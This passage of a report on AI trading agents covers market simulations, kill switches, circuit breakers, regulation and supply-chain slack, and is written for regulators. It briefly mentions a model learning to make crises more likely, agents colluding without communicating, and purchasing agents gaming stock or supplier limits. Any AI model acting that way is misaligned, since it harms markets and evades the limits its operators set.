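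Among agents with strong opinions, tail selling was lower with a single provider (1.44%) than with independent opinions (2.05%). This odd result comes mostly from the square-root rule. Suppose daily volatility is 1%, and earlier trades have left share A with unabsorbed purchases of 25% of a day's volume and share B with unabsorbed sales of the same size. If the agents now sell another 4% of a day's volume in each share, the average of the two prices falls by only 0.04%, compared with 0.2% without the earlier trades. When Kohli made price impact proportional to the amount sold, concentration no longer had a clear effect.

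Agents in this model mainly hold opinions about which shares will beat the others, but a false report about the whole economy can make agents sell everything. Kohli simulated such a report by making agents too pessimistic for five days. When the error affected every provider's agents, the index fell by about 1.2% whatever the mix of providers. When it affected only one provider's agents, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents and 0.19% if it served 10%. Using several providers therefore limits the damage from one faulty or hacked model, but does little about risk rules that all trigger together.

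### Safeguards that work in the simulation

Kohli added each safeguard to the same simulated markets, with the same clients and historical returns, so that differences in the results came from the safeguard rather than luck.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No clear effect |
| Opinions 80% specific to the client instead of 40% | +6% |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% |
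| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading in stress | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | −52% |
| Staged orders, cap and varied rules together | −63% |

Under varied risk rules, agents have different volatility targets, drawdown limits and ways of measuring recent volatility. The cap takes effect once the agents' combined trading reaches 20% of normal volume, and then holds it to 10%. The cap was active on 14.6% of days on its own, but on only 0.7% with the other two safeguards in place. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

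The best safeguard depends on the selling rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail selling by 65%, and spreading orders over five days cut it by 19%. Slower trading helps little here because the agents mostly react to market volatility that they did not cause. When every agent had a drawdown rule, which sells half of a client's shares at once, spreading orders cut tail selling by 34%. Varying the drawdown rules had no clear effect because the clients' different portfolios already made them reach their limits at different times.

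### Learning algorithms and LLMs in a run on a fund

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, so the simulation cannot show how agents that learn or reason would behave. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares learning and reasoning agents in a simulated run on an investment fund. The Q-learning investors, described earlier as withdrawing excessively, learn by trial and error. The LLM investors are separate copies of DeepSeek-R1 that read a description of the situation and decide what to do.

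The fund has 50 investors with £1 each, and 30 of them may withdraw early. To pay out £1, the fund has to sell £1.25 of assets, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ* is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. At a *θ* of 0.6, staying pays £1.20 if nobody withdraws but only £0.79 if the other 29 do. The best choice therefore depends on what the others will do. Withdrawing is always better when *θ* is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above roughly three quarters.

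Both kinds of investor chose correctly at the extremes of *θ*. In between, the Q-learning investors all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The LLM investors split, although they had identical instructions and their randomness setting was zero. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave. Copies of one model can evidently disagree when a question has no single best answer.

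Anand and colleagues then changed the fund so that it paid twice as much or nothing, with the same average return. This risk had made the Q-learning investors withdraw too often, but it hardly changed how the LLM investors behaved. In another version, each investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. The LLM investors all reasoned the same way and decided to withdraw if their estimate was below a certain threshold, which made total withdrawals much more predictable. Giving agents separate information can stop one false report from misleading them all, but it can also lead them to adopt the same selling rule.

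An assessor can't substitute Q-learning agents for LLMs, or the reverse. This experiment also has no market price, so it leaves out the way falling prices trigger further sales.

Other designs include more kinds of trader. Anand and colleagues briefly describe an open-source framework by Lopez-Lira that puts LLM traders in a market with value investors, trend followers, market makers and contrarians. Simulating such a market can show who buys when others sell, which Kohli's formula leaves out. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of learning agent and tested them on hourly cryptocurrency data. Herding agents had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should tailor rules to the type of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits.

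### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for the point at which similar decisions cause a crash. They recorded the trades that Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose in a range of situations, then simulated agents that bought and sold with the same probabilities.

The simulated market runs for an hour and has one stock, worth $100 a share. Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at a different moment from the others. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Price impact can rise up to fivefold when the price becomes volatile.

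Ten minutes into the hour, most agents receive a fake headline that regulators are investigating the company. Without agents, the headline lowers the price by 0.1%. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

| Number of DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash after the headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for the other two models were similar. The same market can absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of just 2.6%, yet 200 agents hold a total of only 60,000 shares. The ten-minute sale runs at a steady 200 shares a second, which the value traders will buy at about $97.50. The agents sell about 230 shares a second on average, which would lower the price only to about $97 if the sales were steady. But each agent sells its whole position in one order, and these sudden orders make the price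 volatile, which increases the impact of later orders.

How much the agents hold relative to the depth of the market matters more than how many there are. Wang and Saxena modelled a thinly traded share in which 200 agents hold $6 million. Causing the same crash in a heavily traded share would take many more agents or much larger positions.

When there was no headline, the outcome depended heavily on which model the agents used. When another trader sold the 120,000 shares, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs, because DeepSeek tended to sell once it had lost money. It took 800 Gemini agents to have much the same effect, because Gemini also bought some of the dips. Luna agents made no difference because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

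This seems to contradict Kohli's finding that the mix of providers hardly affects market-wide selling. But Kohli's agents sell because of risk rules separate from the AI model, so changing the model leaves those rules in place. In Wang and Saxena's market, the model itself decides when to sell. An assessor therefore has to find out whether a fund's sales come from a fixed rule or from the model's judgement before deciding whether a different model would help.

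### Project Logos

Central banks are building their own simulation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) wrote that the Bank of England was working with international counterparts to learn when AI traders might herd and so worsen a crisis. The committee had called for AI-specific stress tests.

*Project Logos* (2026) will put LLM-based fund managers in a simulated market and compare their portfolios with those of managers that follow fixed rules. It will study how the LLMs interpret information and respond to limits over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs the project through its Innovation Hub, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners.

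A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* adds two aims, to see whether the agents amplify stress and to test ways of changing their behaviour. One idea in Breeden's letter is to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives, which would address the externality directly if firms agreed to it. BIS plans a proof of concept and a report but has not published any results.

### Checking a simulation against known crashes

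Kohli's simulated shares resemble real ones in their volatility and in how closely they move together under stress. This resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because the returns come from real data. It also provides little evidence about the agents, since these statistics hardly change when agents hold 15% of the market.

Kohli also replayed seven past crises with agents added. With 10% of the market, the agents would have deepened the 2020 fall in these shares, which was 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the lowest point would have been 1.5 percentage points higher, because the agents sold early and then began to buy back. Nobody can check these estimates of what might have happened, and the historical prices already include the effects of the funds that were selling at the time.

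A better test is whether the simulated sales reproduce the fall in a well-documented crash. In October 1987, US shares lost 31% in four trading days while 3% of them changed hands. At normal volume in Kohli's market, 3% of all shares is about 7.5 days of trading. Even if all those trades had been forced sales and daily volatility had been as high as 4%, the square-root rule would give a fall of only 11%. Bad news explains part of the gap, but the rule may also underestimate how far prices fall once buyers withdraw. Wang and Saxena's market produces a fall and recovery like those of 2010, both after a large sale modelled on that crash and, with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the fake headline alone.

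### Which results depend on the price-impact rule

An assessor should change the impact rule and see which conclusions survive. Kohli did this for the three combined safeguards.

| Assumption about price impact | Tail selling without safeguards | Reduction with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.93% | 60% |
| One and a half times as strong | 3.09% | 65% |
| Proportional to the amount sold | 2.37% | 62% |
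| Up to twice as strong when markets are volatile | 2.47% | 70% |

The percentage reduction stayed between 59% and 70% in all 14 variations Kohli tried, but the amount of tail selling is much less certain. Even with unchanged settings, it was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, probably because each set had only three or four runs. These results are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting the size of a crash.

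Kohli's finding that no level of adoption makes the market collapse depends on the rule for how sales move prices. Under the square-root rule, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, which limits the feedback. When impact was proportional to the amount sold and every agent had a risk rule, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% increased tail selling from 3.1% to 10.5%. When volatile markets could triple price impact instead of doubling it, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely, but all three survived with the safeguards.

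### Whether the agents are realistic and can adapt

None of Kohli's agents is an LLM. Wang and Saxena used real LLM decisions, but only nine answers for each situation, and their results are sensitive to those answers. When they resampled them, the share of runs in which the 120,000-share sale became a crash ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. Anand and colleagues used an older model. An assessor should test the models, instructions and risk rules that firms actually use, and repeat the tests whenever any of these change.

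The right number of agents to simulate is also uncertain. Professional traders told St. Clair that agentic trading was still a long way off. Ordinary investors may be moving faster. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors that Kohli cites, 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, although only 22% used them for decisions about their portfolios. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may also ignore it or act on it days later. Kohli's choice to give agents 5% of the market is therefore a scenario rather than an estimate.

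Kohli's agents also keep the same strategy after a safeguard is introduced, but real firms might change theirs. A firm that knows a cap will soon limit the agents' combined sales has a reason to sell before it takes effect, which could make the first hour of a crash worse. If a sale is spread over five days, traders who see the first fifth can guess that four more are coming and sell ahead of them, as some did to the portfolio insurers in 1987. Risk rules will stay varied only if firms do not all switch to whichever setting has earned the most. Kohli acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility that other traders might anticipate the agents' sales or trade against them.

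In *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), Kazinnik proposes testing whether measures such as withdrawal fees work differently with different kinds of AI, and doubts that LLMs and Q-learning agents would respond alike. A tester can first measure tail selling with and without a safeguard, then retrain the learning agents with the safeguard in place, describe it to the LLM agents, and let each simulated firm choose new risk settings. If most of the improvement then disappears, the safeguard depended on agents not noticing it.

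Firms can also adapt by cutting slack before a crisis begins. In Kohli's market, the formula for price impact stays the same however long prices remain calm, and in Wang and Saxena's market, the value traders are always ready to buy. Real market makers might commit less capital after two quiet years, and funds might hold less cash. The simulation should therefore begin with a long calm period, like the test for the pump manufacturers.

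## Choose limits and halts for trading agents

Several controls limit the harm that a trading agent's orders can do to the market. The firm's software checks each order before sending it, and limits cap the position and losses that the agent can build up. A kill switch lets the firm immediately stop all its orders or only those from one model. The exchange may limit how fast the price of one asset can move, and a circuit breaker can halt trading in that asset or across the market. These controls work best against a single faulty agent, and some can make matters worse when many agents trigger them at the same time.

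### Order checks and Knight Capital

An order check compares each order with fixed limits, such as a maximum value and a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the current price. It catches typing errors and some software faults. It adds only a tiny delay, though it occasionally rejects a large order that the firm meant to send.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to an SEC order of October 2013, Knight had written new software for its router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the software to one of the eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares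 for the customer, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested it, so the server kept sending orders.

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have let almost all of them through. Knight needed to compare running totals of the shares it had sent to market and the shares its customers had ordered. It had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected that limit to the router. The account accumulated about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, together more than 3,000 times the limit.

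A check that only warns people is weaker than one that blocks the order. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, because the trader could dismiss a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

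Even perfect order checks would not have helped the ten bond funds in the opening example. Each fund could sell its £50 million of bonds in ten £5 million orders, all close to the current price, and the price collar would move down as the price fell.

### Position and loss limits

A position limit caps how much an agent can hold, and a loss limit restricts it once it has lost a certain amount. Both protect the firm from bad trades that each pass the order checks but slowly add up. They also prevent some profitable trades and leave the firm with unused capacity, or slack.

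A limit based on volatility removes that slack in calm periods. In the earlier example, a fund with £20 million of capital doubled its holdings to £100 million when daily volatility fell from 2% to 1%, and had to sell £56 million when prices fell by 4% and volatility returned to 2%. Suppose the fund instead calculates its limit from current volatility or 2%, whichever is higher, so that it still holds £50 million after the calm months. The same 4% fall leaves it with £48 million of assets and £18 million of capital, which supports £45 million of assets, so the agent sells only £3 million. In exchange, the fund gives up the return on the other £50 million during the calm months.

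The effect of a loss limit depends on what the agent must do when it reaches the limit. Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same bonds, with a loss limit of £5 million, and the price falls by 5%. If the limit only forbids new purchases, the funds sell nothing, but the market loses ten possible buyers. If it requires them to close their positions, £950 million of bonds goes on sale at once. Setting different limits at different funds would spread out the sales, and in Kohli's simulated market, varied risk rules halved the agents' worst market-wide selling. But a fund that waits may lose more than one that sells, and its lenders may not let it wait.

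### Kill switches and disappearing buyers

A kill switch cancels a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Instead, staff tried to repair the system while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

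Using the switch to stop a trading agent leaves the firm's existing position open. For example, a market maker whose agent is stopped just after buying shares can no longer sell futures to offset the risk. A person may take minutes to decide to use the switch, while an automatic trigger acts at once but sometimes stops an agent that is working properly.

The greater danger to the market is that a kill switch cancels offers to buy as well as orders to sell. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at every penny from £10.00 downwards. A sale of 30,000 shares uses up the offers at three prices and leaves the best remaining offer at £9.97, a price impact of 0.3%. If sudden price moves trigger the kill switches of eight market makers, the same sale uses up the offers at 15 prices and leaves the best at £9.85, an impact of 1.5%. This fivefold increase in price impact also multiplies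 *k*, the further fall that forced sales cause after each 1% fall, by five. If *k* rises from 0.15 to 0.75, an initial fall of 1% grows to 4% instead of 1.2%.

Before the Flash Crash of May 2010, many firms had set their automated systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was going on. CFTC and SEC staff found that these pauses were one reason buyers disappeared for individual shares during the crash. Each pause was prudent for the firm, which could not tell whether the prices it saw were real.

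Kill switches that trigger simultaneously can stop sellers as well as buyers, so their effect on liquidity depends on whether they stop more buying than selling at the prices where they trigger. Market makers can reduce the danger by using different triggers from one another and by responding to volatility in steps, first offering to buy fewer shares at lower prices and withdrawing only as a last resort. If the software itself is faulty, the firm should stop it completely, because it could keep sending unintended orders, as Knight Capital's software did in 2012.

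### Price limits on one asset

Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands for individual shares. For the largest companies, the band during most of the day is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges do not allow trades outside the band, and if the price is stuck at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. These bands would have prevented most of the absurd trades of 2010.

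A steady decline can stay within the bands because the average falls with the price. A share that loses 1% a minute remains about 2.5% below its five-minute average, well inside the band, but loses 26% in half an hour.

Pauses in many assets at once can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 US securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this safely while the fund or some of its holdings were paused, and many funds traded far below the value of their holdings. An agent that needs cash may also respond to a pause in one asset by selling another, which spreads the fall.

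### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when an index falls by a set percentage. In the US, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

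A halt gives buyers time to raise money and check whether news is true, which matters more when agents can complete a round of forced sales every second. It does not reduce anyone's debts, so a fund above its leverage limit must still sell when trading resumes, unless its lender agrees to wait or its owners add capital. A halt in share trading also does not stop sales in markets that remain open, and it prevents funds from selling shares to meet margin calls.

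China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5% soon after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January, the index was down 5% about twelve minutes after the market opened, and down 7% within about two minutes of the restart. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after it had been in force for four trading days.

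The suspected cause is the magnet effect, in which traders sell early to avoid being caught by a halt and so bring the halt closer. Suppose a fund has to sell some shares by the end of the day. Selling now costs an extra 0.5% because buyers are scarce, while being locked in overnight would cost 3%. The fund should sell now if it thinks the chance of a closure is above one in six. Its sale lowers the price, which makes a closure more likely and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

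Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing derive this effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow to hold more shares. They cannot adjust their positions during a halt, so they cut their borrowing as prices near the threshold. This lowers prices and raises volatility, making prices more likely to reach the threshold than they would be without a circuit breaker. Evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay (2003) studied Taiwanese shares, which had daily price limits, and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit, which matters for crashes.

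Chinese shares had other reasons to fall. The currency was weakening, manufacturing data were poor, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to end. The Chinese regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but did have some magnet effect. After the circuit breaker was suspended, the index still closed about 5% lower on 11 January and 6% lower on 26 January. Falls of that size could therefore happen without a circuit breaker, though neither day ended with the 7% loss that had followed both halts. These four days, two with a circuit breaker and two without, are far too few to measure its effect.

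The US circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect, although the exchanges were judging their own mechanism. The design may explain much of the difference from China. After the first halt, US traders knew that the index would have to fall another six percentage points to trigger a second 15-minute halt, whereas traders in China knew that another two points would stop trading until the next day.

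A supervisor who expects many agents should leave wide gaps between thresholds and make the first halt short, because agents can estimate the chance of a closure continuously and similar agents may all decide to sell at the same moment. Deutsche Börse has kept secret the exact price ranges that trigger halts in individual shares on its Xetra system, which makes it harder for traders to time a race to sell before a halt. Agents might still infer the ranges from past halts. An assessor can test for the magnet effect by adding a circuit breaker to a market simulation, telling the agents where the threshold is, and checking whether they sell faster as the price approaches it.

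### Rules in the US, the EU and the UK

All three jurisdictions already have rules on automated trading, and most of them apply whether or not the software uses AI.

| Control | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks | Brokers with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed credit limits or look erroneous | Firms must limit the price, value, volume and number of orders |
| Kill switch | Exchanges offer them, but the SEC's market access rule does not require one by name | Firms must be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately |
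| Halts in one asset | Common price bands for all exchanges | Each trading venue sets its own |
| Market-wide halt | At falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | No common halt triggered by an index |

The US rule on order checks, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, was already in force when Knight failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it. The CFTC has separate principles for futures, which leave much of the detail to exchanges. The EU rules come from MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in 2018, and the UK kept their substance when it left the EU. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

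MiFID II comes closest to addressing joint behaviour. Its detailed rules require a firm to test that its algorithms will not contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working in stressed markets. But firms usually have no access to each other's algorithms. All ten bond funds could pass such a test, because each would test only its own sale. Competition law generally requires an agreement or some form of contact between firms, so it may also fail to cover the trading algorithms that Dou and colleagues found could learn to hold back without communicating.

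### What regulators proposed in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) explains that good risk management at each firm may not be enough, because firms may lack the information or incentive to consider how their actions affect the system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee was concerned that AI-based traders could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. At the time, trading firms that used neural networks mostly ran them within fixed rules and with human involvement, and autonomous strategies were still experimental. The committee chose to monitor the technology, but said it might have to adjust its existing work on hedge funds' leverage if AI made markets more correlated.

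By the following year, the Bank was considering new controls. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that regulators now had to ask whether the financial system could observe and contain the behaviour of models, as well as whether firms could use them well. One option was a guardrail, like a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, as the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

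A market-wide kill switch for one AI model would be useful if the model had a fault or an attacker had manipulated it. But it would also stop any agents that were using the model to buy. To use the switch, the authorities would have to know which orders came from the model. EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind a trade, but each firm chooses its own codes, which do not reveal the AI model. Adding the model's provider and version to those reports would be a modest first step.

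The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, has concentrated on individual firms. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, sets out 12 practices:

- Practices 1 to 4 cover the whole firm: oversight by the board, clear responsibilities, a framework for managing risk, and staff with the right skills.
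- Practices 5 to 10 cover each use of AI: assessing its risk, choosing a suitable model, managing data, explaining results, testing performance and keeping effective human oversight.
- Practices 11 and 12 cover cyber risks and outside suppliers.

*FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the final version, which the FSB released in October, also has 12 practices. The FSB intends them as a menu, not as an international standard. The twelfth, which is for firms to consider how concentrated their AI suppliers are, comes closest to addressing systemic risk. A fund could follow all 12 and still cut its cash from 8% to 2% in the same month as nine other funds.

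Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude as well as threaten liquidity, Jakubowski reported. Later that month, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority and independence that firms give their agents, according to Business Quarter. The committee did not announce a specific limit or halt for AI traders.

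### The case for relying on existing rules

The best argument against new rules is that there is little to regulate yet. Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. As late as June 2026, Breeden found that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The committee took a similar view in November.

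Existing controls also do not depend on how an agent makes its decisions. A price collar rejects a bad order whether it comes from an LLM or a human, and a leverage limit restrains both. Rules written for one kind of model could soon be out of date, and the cost of complying might leave the market to a few large firms, making it less diverse. AI might even reduce the danger. According to the Bank's 2025 report, better risk management could leave fewer leveraged funds exposed to a sudden price move, and more customised investments could make clients' portfolios less alike.

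This argument is convincing for the failure of a single agent. Knight broke an existing rule, and a new rule about AI would have added nothing. The argument is weaker for joint behaviour, because limited use today is little evidence of whether existing rules would cope with widespread use. Safeguards can also take a long time to build. US exchanges began introducing the current price bands almost three years after the Flash Crash. Regulators can collect data and run joint tests now, at modest cost, and wait for the results before imposing new trading limits.

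### What a supervisor should monitor across firms

The most useful figure is one that no firm can calculate alone: how much all the agents would sell after a given fall in price, compared with how much others would buy. A supervisor can ask each fund what its rules would force it to sell, and ask each dealer and market maker how much it would still buy before its own limits or kill switch stopped it. For one bond market, the totals might look like this:

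| Fall in price | Funds would have to sell | Dealers and market makers would still buy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £100 million | £900 million |
| 4% | £300 million | £700 million |
| 6% | £2,000 million | £300 million |

In this example, the market can absorb the forced sales after a 4% fall but not after a 6% fall. The next step is to find out which rules cause the jump. If six funds have stop-loss orders at 5%, for example, they could set those orders at different levels or hold more cash.

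Firms' answers may be wrong, particularly if an LLM decides when to sell, so the supervisor should check them by running the agents together. It could build on the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, in which firms said how they would act in a market crisis and could then respond to the others' actions. A version for agents could run many more rounds.

The supervisor should also track several causes of joint selling:

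- how much the funds' holdings overlap, and how much of their cash and borrowing capacity is unused
- which model, version and data supplier each agent depends on
- how correlated the agents' trades are, especially under stress
- when firms change their agents' limits or instructions
- incidents and near misses, including occasions when staff used a kill switch.

Counting suppliers is hard. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), research published by the European Central Bank found that shared technology can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks. A fund that trades with a model and a bank that scores loans with the same model could both have trouble if it fails.

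The Bank of England already draws on surveys, market data and conversations with firms, and its 2025 report lists incident reporting and system-wide exercises as possible additions. An annual survey is too slow for agents that recalculate their limits every day. The Bank points out that market data may not immediately show AI's effects, because firms use AI inside their own processes.

Publishing the totals would let funds see that they are relying on the same buyers. It would also show other traders where pushing the price slightly could trigger many forced sales. It would be safer for the supervisor to tell each fund privately how many sales are likely at the same trigger as its own.

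### Who answers when no agent broke a rule

If an agent breaks a rule, its firm is responsible, and a manager may be too. Hall warned in 2024 that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named managers accountable for their part of a firm. The regulator can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there.

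This gives the regulator little basis for action in a case like that of the ten bond funds, if they all sold within their limits. No manager failed to prevent a breach, because there was none. Suing the funds would also be difficult, since each can show that its sale alone would have had little effect on the price. Blaming the AI provider makes sense only if the model was faulty, but these agents did what their owners wanted.

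One solution is to make the supervisor responsible for the funds' combined positions and each fund responsible for its share. Only the supervisor can add up the positions, so it should have to explain any failure to act on a dangerous total. Once it has told a fund that its selling rule is part of the problem, the fund can no longer claim it did not know. The supervisor could then require the fund to change the selling rule, hold more cash or show why neither is necessary, with a named manager responsible for the reply, and treat ignoring the notice as a violation.

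Under this arrangement, funds may take more risk if they expect the supervisor to warn them in time, and they may all respond to a warning by moving to the same new trigger. The supervisor could instead charge funds for the sales they would add in a crisis. In the table above, a fund that would sell £400 million after a 6% fall accounts for a fifth of the total, so it would pay a fifth of the charge. The charge would give the fund's agent a reason to hold more cash than the fund would otherwise find worthwhile, but the supervisor would have to estimate the damage from a crash to set the charge.

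Any of these approaches needs records of who gave an agent its authority. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee, in its work on agents that act for consumers, found that questions of liability and compensation remain unresolved. Firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. For trading agents, the record should also include the model's version, its instructions and the limits in force at the time. Otherwise, nobody could tell after a crash whether ten firms had each made the same decision or whether one supplier's update had caused all ten to trade the same way.

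## Decide who keeps spare stock, suppliers and staff, and who pays

Trading controls mostly stop an agent from placing harmful orders. In a supply chain, the harm more often comes from orders that an agent stops placing, such as those that kept a second supplier in business. A firm can forbid some of these cuts or penalize its agent for making them. If the slack mainly protects other firms, someone else may have to require it or pay for it.

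### Limits on an agent's cost-cutting

The simplest limit is a minimum stock. Suppose a pump manufacturer requires its purchasing agent to keep at least 15 days of stock. The rule has to apply to each essential part separately, or the agent could average 15 days by holding 28 days of £2 seals and two days of £80 controllers.

A minimum also needs an exception for emergencies. Without one, production would stop with 15 days of controllers still on the shelf, or the agent would bid for scarce parts to restore the minimum. The manufacturer should decide in advance who may release the stock and how long the agent has to rebuild it.

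A firm can also include the cost of rare outages in its agent's objective. In the earlier example, a second supplier cost £3,000 a year and was worth £8,000 a year to the firm and its customers together. If the firm charges its agent that £8,000 for relying on a single supplier, the agent will keep the second one. This stops working if the agent can lower the charge after a few quiet years, so people should set the charge and review it regularly. If they set it too high, the agent will buy slack that nobody needs.

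A firm can also require a manager's approval before the agent drops a supplier, so that someone checks whether competitors are leaving it too. Large cuts in orders should need approval as well. If the agent cuts plant B's share of orders from 30% to 1%, plant B stays on the approved list but may close its production line. Few other decisions should need approval, because a manager who receives hundreds of requests a week will soon approve them without reading them.

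The agent can nominally meet a limit on purchases from any one supplier, say 60%, by splitting its orders between two suppliers that use the same plant. The limit should therefore apply to plants, including those further up the chain. The smaller supplier also needs spare capacity. If it normally provides 40% of the controllers and can raise its output by a quarter, the manufacturer will get only half of what it needs when the main supplier fails.

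All these rules stop an agent from keeping too little slack, whereas the spending limit that Long and colleagues tested in the Beer Game stops it from ordering too much. A firm that uses both should relax the spending limit after an outage.

### Time to recover and time to survive

The chance of a rare outage is usually the hardest number to estimate. Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, describe a stress test that leaves this estimate until last. It removes one plant at a time from a model of the supply chain and compares two periods. The time to recover is how long the plant would take to return to full operation, and the time to survive is how long the firm could keep meeting demand without it. If the plant recovers first, the firm loses nothing. Otherwise, for each product,

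lost sales = demand during the recovery time − stock − what other plants can make in that time.

The software then searches for the response that loses the least profit, such as giving scarce parts to the products with the highest margins.

Suppose a pump manufacturer sells 1,000 pumps a week and earns £200 on each. One of its parts comes from a plant that would need eight weeks to recover from an outage. No other plant makes the part, and the manufacturer has three weeks of stock. In an outage it would lose five weeks of sales, which would have earned it £1 million. It could prevent this loss by holding five more weeks of stock. If storage and financing cost 20% of the stock's value each year, the cost of this protection depends heavily on the price of the part.

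| Part | Value of five more weeks of stock | Yearly cost | Worth paying if the yearly outage risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal at £2 | £10,000 | £2,000 | 0.2% |
| Controller at £80 | £400,000 | £80,000 | 8% |

The last column is the yearly cost divided by £1 million. The extra seals are probably worth buying, even without a precise estimate of the risk. If the risk is 2%, the extra controllers are too expensive for the manufacturer, but it could afford to pay another plant up to £20,000 a year to be ready to deliver within three weeks. If each missing pump also cost the customers £800, the total loss would be £5 million, and the extra controllers would be worth buying at any risk above 1.6%.

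Suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they can recover. If the plant took twelve weeks instead of eight, the manufacturer would lose £1.8 million. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore calculate the time to survive first, and ask for a careful estimate of the recovery time only where the time to survive is short.

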